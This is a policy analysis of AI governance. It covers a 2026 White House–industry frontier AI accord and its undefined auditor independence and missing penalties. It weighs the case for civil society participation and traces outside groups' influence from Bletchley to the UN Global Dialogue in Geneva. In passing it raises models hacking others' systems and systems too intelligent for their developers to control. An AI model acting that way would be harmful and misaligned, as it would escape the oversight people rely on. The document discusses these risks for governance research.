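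Reactions have varied most over the commitment on outside assessment. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as requiring independent audits. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

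The wording of the accord allows both descriptions. It calls on companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. But it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Each company can therefore choose how independent its audits are, and two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a skilled team wide access, while the other might hire the firm that helped design its controls and ask it to look at only a few of them.

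Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter standards for auditors would help her business. Her point is still correct, and accounting shows why it matters. Companies have always chosen and paid the accountants who check their books. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred audit firms from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, required audit committees of independent directors, and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The AI accord includes an outside auditor and a board committee, but no body to inspect the auditors.

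Duball writes that an independent committee of each company's board reviews internal progress reports on the controls. Desai adds that the committee oversees the assessors' findings and the company's response. Neither account mentions a duty to publish the findings or send them to the government.

A board committee can check a company's leaders only if its directors can displease whoever elects them without losing their seats. At Meta and at xAI's owner, SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to replace a director who causes trouble, even one who is formally independent. Anthropic's directors are in a somewhat better position, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of them.

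The agreement sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, but that is a separate matter from companies neglecting their controls. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, and has done so when companies ignored their own privacy policies. In California, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow these commitments if it writes them into its published safety framework.

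For now, pressure on OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach has come from a class action filed in a San Francisco court by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow. The suit relies on computer-crime law that predates the accord.

At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump said the models are so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to get into them. Bremmer and Suleyman had started from the same observation but reached the opposite conclusion, that regulators need the staff and the legal access to examine models directly.

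| Feature | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later sixteen | Six companies |
| Main promises | Testing, security, labelling of AI content, public reporting | Internal controls, outside assessment, board oversight |
| Outside scrutiny | Some testing by independent experts | Auditors or evaluators, with independence left undefined |
| Who gets the information | The public, governments and other companies | A committee of the company's board |
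| Penalty for a breach | None | None announced |

The 2023 commitments said little about how a company should organise itself to keep them. The new accord improves on this by giving named parts of the company a job to do, but it is weaker than the commitments on disclosure.

### What such accords do well and what they leave out

Governments and companies can reach joint accords quickly. The 2023 commitments came less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The problem of models hacking into other people's systems had been public for only months when the 2026 accord addressed it, and the accord did not need a majority in Congress, which has yet to pass any of its frontier AI bills. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard when the technology changes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian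 think tank, sees the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open (Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

Voluntary accords also bring in people who know the systems. An official working alone might not have known to ask for monitoring of a model's alignment as well as its capabilities. But officials could get most of that expertise by consulting the companies before writing a binding rule, so this benefit, unlike speed, doesn't depend on the accord being voluntary.

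Requiring unanimity also limits the text, which can demand no more than the most reluctant company will accept. According to Duball, Amodei had been the most vocal advocate of slowing frontier development, and he said after the meeting that ways of dealing with the risks were "still under discussion". None of the four points slows that development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

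Supporters can answer, as Zuckerberg told reporters, that the accord is "a start" and not the only thing the companies will ever do. But Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. An accord could leave the public with weaker protection than no accord at all if legislators treat it as a reason to wait, or it could speed up a law if they use it as a first draft, as California did with the companies' safety frameworks. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, which makes the second outcome less likely while he is in office.

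The accord also falls well short of what Bremmer and Suleyman proposed. It met two of their conditions, since companies signed it and the government could have refused the text. But they also asked for binding law, regulators with access to the models, coverage of every country, and seats for scientists, unions and civil society. The accord covers six American companies and no Chinese ones. People who cite the technopolar argument to support the accord are using only the part that gives companies a role.

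Leaving out everyone else can make it harder to check whether companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments because companies had promised to tell the public certain things, and researchers could see whether they had. If the new assessments go only to company boards, outsiders will find it much harder to check on the six companies.

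## Why should civil society, academics and critics have a part, and why not?

People who object to agreements made without outside groups, such as the White House accord, give four main reasons. Outside groups know about harms that officials and companies miss. The people a rule affects deserve a say in it. Someone with no stake in the product has to check the companies' claims. A wider mix of participants also makes regulatory capture harder. These reasons support different degrees of influence, and most don't justify giving outside groups a share in the decision.

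### Knowledge of harms

AI systems often harm people long before anyone in charge hears of it. In Citizen Lab's *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026), the Canadian lawyer Cynthia Khoo says that "those hardest hit often see the future first". Officials and companies don't reliably look for these harms, because the victims tend to be poor or hard to reach and companies have little to gain from looking. If this is right, rules written without outsiders will miss harms that somebody already knew about.

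Civil society groups can challenge systems that a parliament has authorised, as they did with the Dutch government's SyRI. The system combined official records to predict who might commit welfare fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation took the state to court, and in 2020 judges in The Hague ruled that the system violated the right to private life. Academics have also found problems that companies missed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial products, including one of Microsoft's, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time, but the worst was wrong about darker-skinned women about 35 percent of the time.

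Both examples concern AI that was already in use. Nobody has yet experienced the worst harms people fear from frontier models, and the early signs of them tend to appear in a company's internal tests. BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, an open letter that Canadian groups and academics sent to ministers in autumn 2025, lists ten kinds of harm, from algorithms that underpay workers to sexual deepfakes, but does not include a model that its developers cannot control. Some academics study that danger, but the argument from knowledge is much stronger for harms from widely used models than for catastrophic risks.

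The main weakness of this argument is that a government can get the knowledge by asking for it. Drug regulators, for example, collect patients' reports of side effects without giving patients a vote on approvals. But officials can ignore what they hear, as Colombia's science ministry seems largely to have done with its AI roadmap. Someone who understands a harm may also notice that a draft clause fails to cover it, but only if they see the draft in time. So the argument supports including people with this knowledge in the drafting, but hardly in the final decision.

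### Legitimacy and the all-affected principle

The argument from legitimacy rests on the all-affected principle, that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, so it would hold even if outsiders had no special knowledge. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place and what political content people see. It concludes that citizens must have a right to deliberate on how these systems use data, what their objectives are and how people can get redress.

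The difficulty is deciding who counts as affected. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a company release a model worldwide. A translator in Nairobi may lose her work if it says yes, but will be unaffected if it says no. On a narrow reading, only people affected by the actual decision should take part in it, so her right to take part would depend on what the government decides.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, avoids this circle by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which means almost everybody in the world on almost every question. In an ideal world, he writes, everyone would vote on everything in one global democracy, though he grants that this may be politically impossible and perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is. He thinks including people who turn out to be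 unaffected does no harm, because if they vote purely on their interests, they'll vote at random and make no difference to the result. He also counts people not yet born, and because they cannot vote, he argues that today's majorities have a democratic duty to protect them by law.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then can't identify who should decide, which was its original purpose. For frontier AI, the principle would give a say to eight billion people, so it gives no reason to include one campaign group rather than another.

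Warren responds by counting only essential interests, those that bear on a person's ability to run and develop their own life, and by giving people a stronger claim the more a decision affects those interests. The translator who loses her livelihood then has a much better claim than someone who finds chatbots annoying. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the* also finds that giving people a say in proportion to their stakes fits best with a view of democracy as a way of adding up interests. Warren adds that people can have a say through protest, the right to bring a claim, or representation by an advocacy group, as well as through a vote. This version is workable and gives outside groups a role, but somebody has to judge whose interests are essential, and that will usually be a government.

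Other philosophers reject the principle, and some would give a say only to those whom the law coerces (the all-subjected principle). On that view, the American export order of June 2026 gave a claim to the people at Anthropic who had to obey it, but none to the foreign customers who lost access. Warren objects that this leaves out effects that cross borders, which are often the ones that matter. *Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a people may do to outsiders instead of giving outsiders a vote, much as individuals may run their own lives so long as they don't injure others. Americans could then keep making decisions about American AI companies, provided they didn't harm people abroad. This is attractive, but someone still has to decide whether people abroad have been harmed, and they are the obvious people to ask.

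Even if affected people deserve a say, it doesn't follow that organisations should have that say on their behalf, because the organisations may not represent them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a judgment by the governed that someone is using power rightfully. Participation helps to produce that judgment only if people find the representation credible, can understand the reasons for a decision, and can challenge it and sometimes win. Giving a seat to an NGO that most of the public has never heard of would do little to meet any of these conditions.

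*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's constitution, the public document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, is transparent but was not authorised by any democratic body. The paper calls for public mechanisms to settle such principles but doesn't specify their form. Its argument counts against companies deciding alone, but it supports giving the decision to an elected legislature at least as well as it supports giving outside groups a part.

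### Checking the companies' claims

A company's safety promises mean little if only the company, or people who depend on it, can check whether it keeps them. Governments cannot always provide an independent check, because they may have a stake too. The Pentagon, for example, was both a customer for Claude and a party to a bitter dispute over the limits on its use. So there is a case for checks by people who neither sell nor buy the product.

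In a widely used account by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, people are accountable when they must inform a forum about their conduct, the forum can question them, and it can pass judgment with consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) turns this into a scale. The top grade requires all three conditions, plus an independent forum and a record of enforcement. An arrangement that relies on self-reporting is "strained", and one with no competent forum or no consequences is "failing". The White House accord would probably count as failing because it has no announced penalty.

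Outside groups can fill some of the gaps by gathering information and starting a debate, as researchers did when they scored companies on their 2023 promises. But those researchers could not punish any company, which usually takes a regulator or a court.

Outside groups that will check a rule should mostly stay out of writing it, because people who do both may go easy on their own work. To check it, they need access to the models and freedom to publish. But they should see at least the clauses on access and disclosure while they can still change them, because nobody can use a duty to disclose until it is in the rule, and companies have little reason to propose one.

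### A counterweight to industry

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake tend to out-organise large groups whose members each have a little. An AI company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists against a rule that would cost it a billion dollars, but no citizen has reason to hire one for a rule that would save each of them a few dollars. Officials therefore hear mostly from industry. The argument for including organised opponents is that they will notice favours to industry and object publicly.

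In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the table whenever the regulator negotiates with a company, and the same right as the regulator to sue. Because a company might capture the group as well, they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

Looser proposals tend to assume that participation prevents capture. The Global Commission on Internet Governance, quoted in Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance*, defined the multistakeholder model as one in which affected parties can take part "yet where no single interest can unilaterally capture control". But participation does not guarantee this. Companies can have more seats, staff and time, and then a few critics only make the outcome look balanced. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal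 answers this objection better because a group that loses the argument still has its information and its right to sue.

### Objections to including outside groups

Many people think elected governments already represent the public, and someone who votes and also belongs to a well-connected NGO has two ways to influence a rule while most people have one. This is a serious objection to giving civil society a part, but representation through elections has gaps. Foreigners have no vote, presidents make agreements with companies that no legislature approves, and officials fill in the details after a law has passed. In spring 2025, seven members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act complained about the draft Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the Act. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were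 alarmed that assessing and reducing certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". Even elected politicians can therefore lose control of their own law, although they had a mandate from voters to object, which NGOs lack.

NGOs have no electoral mandate, and they differ greatly in whom they represent and who funds them. Their defenders answer that nobody elects the heads of AI companies either, who have much more say in the rules. That is a fair reply when a company objects, but it doesn't answer voters, who may reasonably want neither NGOs nor companies to decide.

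Wider participation can also delay the rules while the technology moves on. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It was due on 2 May 2025 and came out ten weeks late, on 10 July. Outside groups were not the only cause of the delay. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reported both widespread criticism and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies.

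Some security matters need secrecy. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, a public consultation on the details would have helped attackers. But secrecy need not exclude every outsider. Since 2015, the American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearance, who can argue for privacy and civil liberties. General rules, such as how quickly a company must report a weakness, don't need to be secret.

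Finally, few people outside the companies have trained or tested a frontier model. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* notes that it is difficult to know whose guidance on ethics is credible, because lawyers, computer scientists, philosophers and industry practitioners all claim expertise in it. But many of the questions are not technical. Engineers may be able to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but their expertise cannot settle how much of that risk the public should accept.

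| Objection | Does it count against consulting outside groups? | Does it count against giving them a share in the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Elected governments represent the public | No, since they can listen and still decide | Yes, at least where the government is democratic and its legislature takes part |
| NGOs are unelected | No, since nobody needs a mandate to give evidence | Yes |
| Delay | Only if the consultation has no deadline | Yes, since every veto is another chance to stall |
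| Secrecy | Yes for live security details, no for general rules | Yes for live security details, less so for general rules |
| Rare expertise | Only on technical methods | On technical methods, but not on how much risk to accept |

A share in the drafting avoids most of the trouble about elections, because an elected body can still reject the text.

### Multistakeholder governance as cover for companies

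Some critics object to multistakeholder governance for the opposite reason, that it lets companies in. Harris Gleckman, who used to run the environmental unit of the UN's centre on transnational corporations, argues in *Multistakeholderism* that it gives multinational companies a public standing they should not have. He points out that in a national democracy, businesses lobby parliament but have no formal place inside it. In a multistakeholder body they get "a full seat at the table", and because membership is voluntary, they can leave whenever they dislike its direction.

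Gleckman is especially worried about the convener, whoever sets the body up. The convener decides which categories of participant to include and who represents each. A single NGO might represent academics, the media and religious bodies at once. Conveners want participants who are likely to cooperate, so they generally leave out people the likely outcome would hurt, and there are no agreed rules against this.

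Taggart and Abraham, in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, describe multistakeholderism as the norm that everyone who affects a global problem, or is affected by it, should help to address it. The all-affected principle is narrower and covers only the people affected. If a factory pollutes a river, that principle includes the villagers downstream. Multistakeholderism also includes the factory, because of its power. There may be practical reasons to include the factory, but it doesn't share the villagers' democratic claim to take part.

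The political scientists Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis judge whether a body is really "multistakeholder" by who holds authority under its procedural rules. If one class of participant can command and the rest must obey, the body is a hierarchy and isn't multistakeholder, even if many people attend. They class the UN's ITU as mainly a hierarchy because only its member states can vote on its treaties. In a multistakeholder body, the participants share authority. Different classes of participant have different powers at ICANN, while all have much the same powers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet by rough consensus. By this test, an expert group that only advises a government isn't multistakeholder governance. Raymond and DeNardis also found that several important parts of internet governance were closer to industry self-regulation.

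Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, cites their work in arguing that the label "multistakeholder" is too crude and that processes that are not very open have appropriated it. He would score each process on four criteria instead of asking whether it is multistakeholder.

Gleckman would rather have governments decide after "multi-constituency" consultations. Companies would lose their seat, but outside groups would also go back to only being consulted, and the decision would rest with states that include harsh dictatorships. CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*, a defence of the multistakeholder model, counts Russia and China among the model's declared enemies. Campaigners who want states to take back control should ask what those states would do with it, though their opposition doesn't prove that the model is good. Gleckman's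 objection is most persuasive for voluntary bodies whose convener picks the members, and weaker where a law fixes who takes part and a legislature keeps the final say.

### The critic's choice: join or stay out

A critic invited to help write the rules has to guess whether taking part will change them or only make them look better. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned AI developers against "participation-washing", in which an organisation cites people's involvement as proof of its good conduct without giving them real power. The idea resembles "ethics washing", a term the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger used after serving on an EU expert group.

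The European Commission appointed 52 people to that group and asked them for guidelines on trustworthy AI. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 from companies and their lobby associations, ten from consumer protection and civil rights organisations, and four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. After several workshops, their proposed list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

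Industry members pressed for the term to be removed, and the guidelines published in April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Instead, they describe "tensions" between principles that people should weigh up. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud", though still the best in the world on its subject. He argued that industry cultivates ethical debates to postpone regulation. Häggström (2019), who had worked with him on passages that were left out of the final version, agreed. If they are right, the complaint that outside groups cause delay should be directed at companies instead, since a long discussion with ethicists can benefit them.

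Academics as well as industry pushed for deletions. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become too intelligent to control, was removed after two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. A footnote remained. So one set of outside experts prevailed over another. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of an organisation are more likely to get a hearing if they can credibly threaten to leave. The threat seems to work best before publication, and when it comes from people whose names the convener needs.

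Metzinger stayed until the end and then criticised the result in public. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* records that, a year later, he and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, said the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts when it wrote its plans for AI legislation. Yet the defeat in 2019 was less final than it looked. The AI Act of 2024 bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police and requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines, though it excludes military uses. It would be hard to show that Metzinger's deleted list influenced the Act, since campaigners outside the group wanted much the same things.

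Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that had a member on the same EU expert group, joined the Partnership on AI, which Bremmer and Suleyman later held up as a model. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for harms to human rights. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role was shrinking and that the partnership had not changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it saw that the partnership's publications could never take that position.

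The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that it worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, but outsiders had little means of checking whether this was true. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, the partnership published its list of members but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a policy paper. This practice associates a human rights group with every paper and leaves it unable to show which parts it changed or opposed. Access Now's disagreement over bans was probably reason enough to leave anyway, because a body that needs companies' agreement is unlikely to call for a ban on what they sell.

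Civil society groups have more recently faced the same choice between staying and leaving. On 2 April 2025 Reporters Without Borders left the talks on the EU's Code of Practice, citing missing safeguards for the right to information and the industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. The human rights group WITNESS stayed and tried to influence the text. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS wrote that the final version made progress but that the real test was still to come. The process had more than 1,000 participants and was never likely to stop because one left, so Reporters Without Borders gave up its influence on the drafting mainly for the publicity.

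Canadian groups tried to solve this problem by jointly refusing to take part. In October 2025 the government gave the public thirty days to comment on a national AI strategy. More than 160 organisations and experts signed the open letter refusing, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*. They declined to "participate in and validate" a process whose outcome they thought the government had already decided. Some had been through a similar consultation on an earlier AI bill. The signatories wanted a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a survey without leading questions.

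The critics then opened their own consultation on 21 January 2026, with separate routes for the public, experts and small community gatherings, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). This gave the critics a public record of their evidence, which neither Access Now nor Reporters Without Borders got simply by leaving. But no official has to read it, and ministers can report the results of the thirty-day survey as the respondents' views.

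## How much influence have outside groups had at AI summits and the United Nations?

The host of an international AI meeting draws up the guest list, so critics often can't choose whether to take part. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Over those three years, hosts admitted outside groups to more sessions, but the groups' influence on the resulting documents hardly grew and didn't clearly go beyond consultation at any meeting.

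| Meeting | Outside groups let in | What stayed closed to them | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Invited universities and non-profits | Talks on the text, most of the second day | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Invited academics and civil society, at the ministers' session | The leaders' session | Declarations by states, commitments by 16 companies |
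| Paris, February 2025 | Members of a steering committee and working groups, many other guests | Parts of the main summit | Statement by about 60 countries, without the US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Accredited organisations and the general public | The day of the prime minister's speech, decisions on the agenda | Declaration by more than 90 countries, including the US and China |
| Geneva, July 2026 | Accredited organisations | The later talks between governments | Summary by the two chairs, which no state signed |

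### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain called the first summit on the risks of frontier AI and invited a few dozen universities and non-profits, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study AI's effects on society. They joined ministers and company executives for the first day's discussions. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group, mostly governments and companies, which agreed that states should help test new models before release.

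Two days before the summit opened, more than a hundred organisations, academics and campaigners wrote to Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. The signatories complained that the government had shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting and was preoccupied with speculative dangers.

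The letter came too late to affect the Bletchley Declaration. Governments had negotiated the text beforehand and published it on the first day, so even the outsiders at the summit could only react to it. The declaration mentions fairness, bias and privacy, but only briefly, and is mostly about frontier risks.

Those frontier risks were on the agenda partly because other outsiders had pressed for them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which makes it hard to say whose opinion swayed the British government. Still, the people who wrote to Sunak in October were objecting in part to the success of a rival group of outsiders, who had influenced the agenda before the invitations went out.

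At the Seoul summit, heads of government and company executives met by video on the first day, and academics and civil society joined the ministers' session on the second. The main result was the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks. Under one clause, companies will explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing their models' risks, so a company that consults none of them can comply by saying so.

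### Paris

Before France's much bigger summit, the organisers consulted thousands of members of the public and about 200 expert organisations, and put outsiders on a steering committee and in working groups. The final statement was about inclusion, sustainability, work and AI in the public interest, and was much closer to the concerns of the Bletchley letter than the Bletchley Declaration had been.

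President Macron's government wanted a summit about opportunity and investment anyway, so the consultation may not have caused this change. Outside groups also didn't agree that the result was an improvement. Campaigners worried about catastrophic risk thought the statement had dropped the subject, and Access Now called the summit a missed opportunity for governance based on human rights.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit statement. The British government said it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The summit text that best reflected many campaigners' priorities therefore lacked the signature of the United States, the government with the most authority over frontier AI companies.

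### New Delhi and the participation paradox

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how India handled participation. Before the summit, the Indian government set up working groups and expert engagement groups, and accredited events run by other organisations. Both the main programme and the side events included civil society sessions, and the general public could attend. The government later published the working groups' results on its IndiaAI website. India could fairly claim to have provided better access than any earlier host.

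But on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives, the organisers did not let civil society in. Security might explain a shorter guest list that day, but the executives were still admitted. Modi posed for photographs hand in hand with the heads of mostly American technology companies.

Hickok and colleagues call the general pattern a "participation paradox". Hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels, but still largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. At Delhi, they write, the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". The panels had little connection to the talks among governments, so negotiators did not have to consider even a good argument made to a full room.

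The four people who wrote this already had some access. They work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups and academics, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Their side event drew more than 400 people. They had an obvious interest in asking for more influence, but they also knew what their existing access could achieve.

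The Delhi declaration endorsed multistakeholder cooperation and emphasised access to AI, national sovereignty and the needs of poorer countries. Those themes probably came more from India's position as host than from the panels. Hickok and colleagues think the declaration does little on human rights. It also has no means of tracking whether states keep their voluntary promises.

The summit series also has no secretariat and no standard procedure for receiving outside contributions, so each host starts again. Switzerland's role as host in 2027 became official only during the Delhi summit, which left small organisations little time to raise money or find out whom to lobby.

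### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN promised a more stable arrangement in August 2025, when its member states adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The resolution created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue where governments and others would discuss cooperation and share good practice. The Dialogue has no power to make or enforce rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that military AI is explicitly outside its scope.

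NGOs, universities and companies could attend the UN meeting if the UN accredited them, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Nobody could attend in a personal capacity. That rule is understandable for a UN meeting, but it excluded independent critics unless an organisation sent them.

Over the two days, the programme gave three and a half hours to plenary segments for governments and one hour to a separate segment for everyone else, followed by a shared 90-minute closing session. The four thematic discussions ran two at a time, so an organisation that could afford to send only one person had to miss half of them or keep changing rooms.

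One state and one "stakeholder" co-chaired each thematic discussion and helped design it, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the safety discussion with Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, which Access Now left in 2020. The UN also counts industry as a stakeholder, so co-chairing doesn't guarantee campaign groups a seat.

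Other participants signed up in advance to speak, and the UN said their points would go forward "for consideration" in the chairs' summary, according to a UN transcript. This was essentially consultation. Civil society did get some prominent speaking roles. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a closing-session keynote, which his organisation published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). He told delegates that AI development was not inevitable, and that they were rushing to design institutions for it before getting digital governance right.

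Reported attendance at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance ranges from 2,200 to more than 4,200 people. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gives delegations from 163 countries but no total number of people. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, cites the UN's list of frequently asked questions for the figure of more than 4,200, which the EU's diplomatic service also gives. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 people, from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the chairs spoke of 2,200 just after the meeting. Some of these figures may count registrations and others arrivals, and none of them measures influence.

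The written consultation drew over 1,500 submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent more submissions than any other group, and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Most groups put safety first, and only governments ranked building up countries' capacity first.

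The final order of themes was closer to the governments' ranking. Resolution 79/325 lists safe and trustworthy AI first, but the programme put it third, after AI's opportunities and implications and the gaps in capacity between countries. Aneja and Gupta object to this order because they think it assumes more access to AI is always good. The order of sessions is a small matter, and safety got an hour more than either of the first two themes, but the order does show that sending the most submissions was not enough to set the agenda.

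### What civil society asked for and what the chairs wrote

On 31 July, five coalitions of civil society groups used the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) to publish what they wanted the chairs' summary of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance to include. The chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network sets out on its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

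| What the coalitions wanted | Closest point among the four areas of convergence |
|---|---|
| A statement that international human rights law already applies to AI | Everyone must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout AI's life cycle |
| Bans or moratoriums on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring | None |
| A precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and deploying AI | AI has promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks |
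| Mandatory assessments of environmental and human rights impacts | None |
| Support for countries to develop and govern AI, beyond just using it | Countries need capacity as well as access |
| Meaningful participation by civil society | Governing AI needs stronger "multistakeholder engagement" |

The coalitions did best when they asked for something governments already wanted, such as capacity. When they asked for a prohibition or a legal duty, the summary's areas of convergence, where the chairs recorded the agreement they saw, either used vaguer wording or left the demand out. Individual demands can still appear in the summary's account of the discussions, but governments can ignore those more easily than the areas of convergence.

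The proposed bans were not especially radical, since the General Assembly had called on states in 2024 to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The coalitions cited that resolution. Global Partners Digital (2026) had also asked the chairs, just before the meeting, to include such "red lines" in the official outcome.

The chairs had little leeway because governments disagreed about human rights. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, according to EJIL: Talk!. Neither did Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. Getting human rights into the areas of convergence at all may have been an achievement, though those governments could deserve as much credit as civil society.

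Even the people who chaired the safety session did not get everything they wanted. Two weeks after the summary came out, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora (2026) wrote in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The four areas of convergence include no such requirement.

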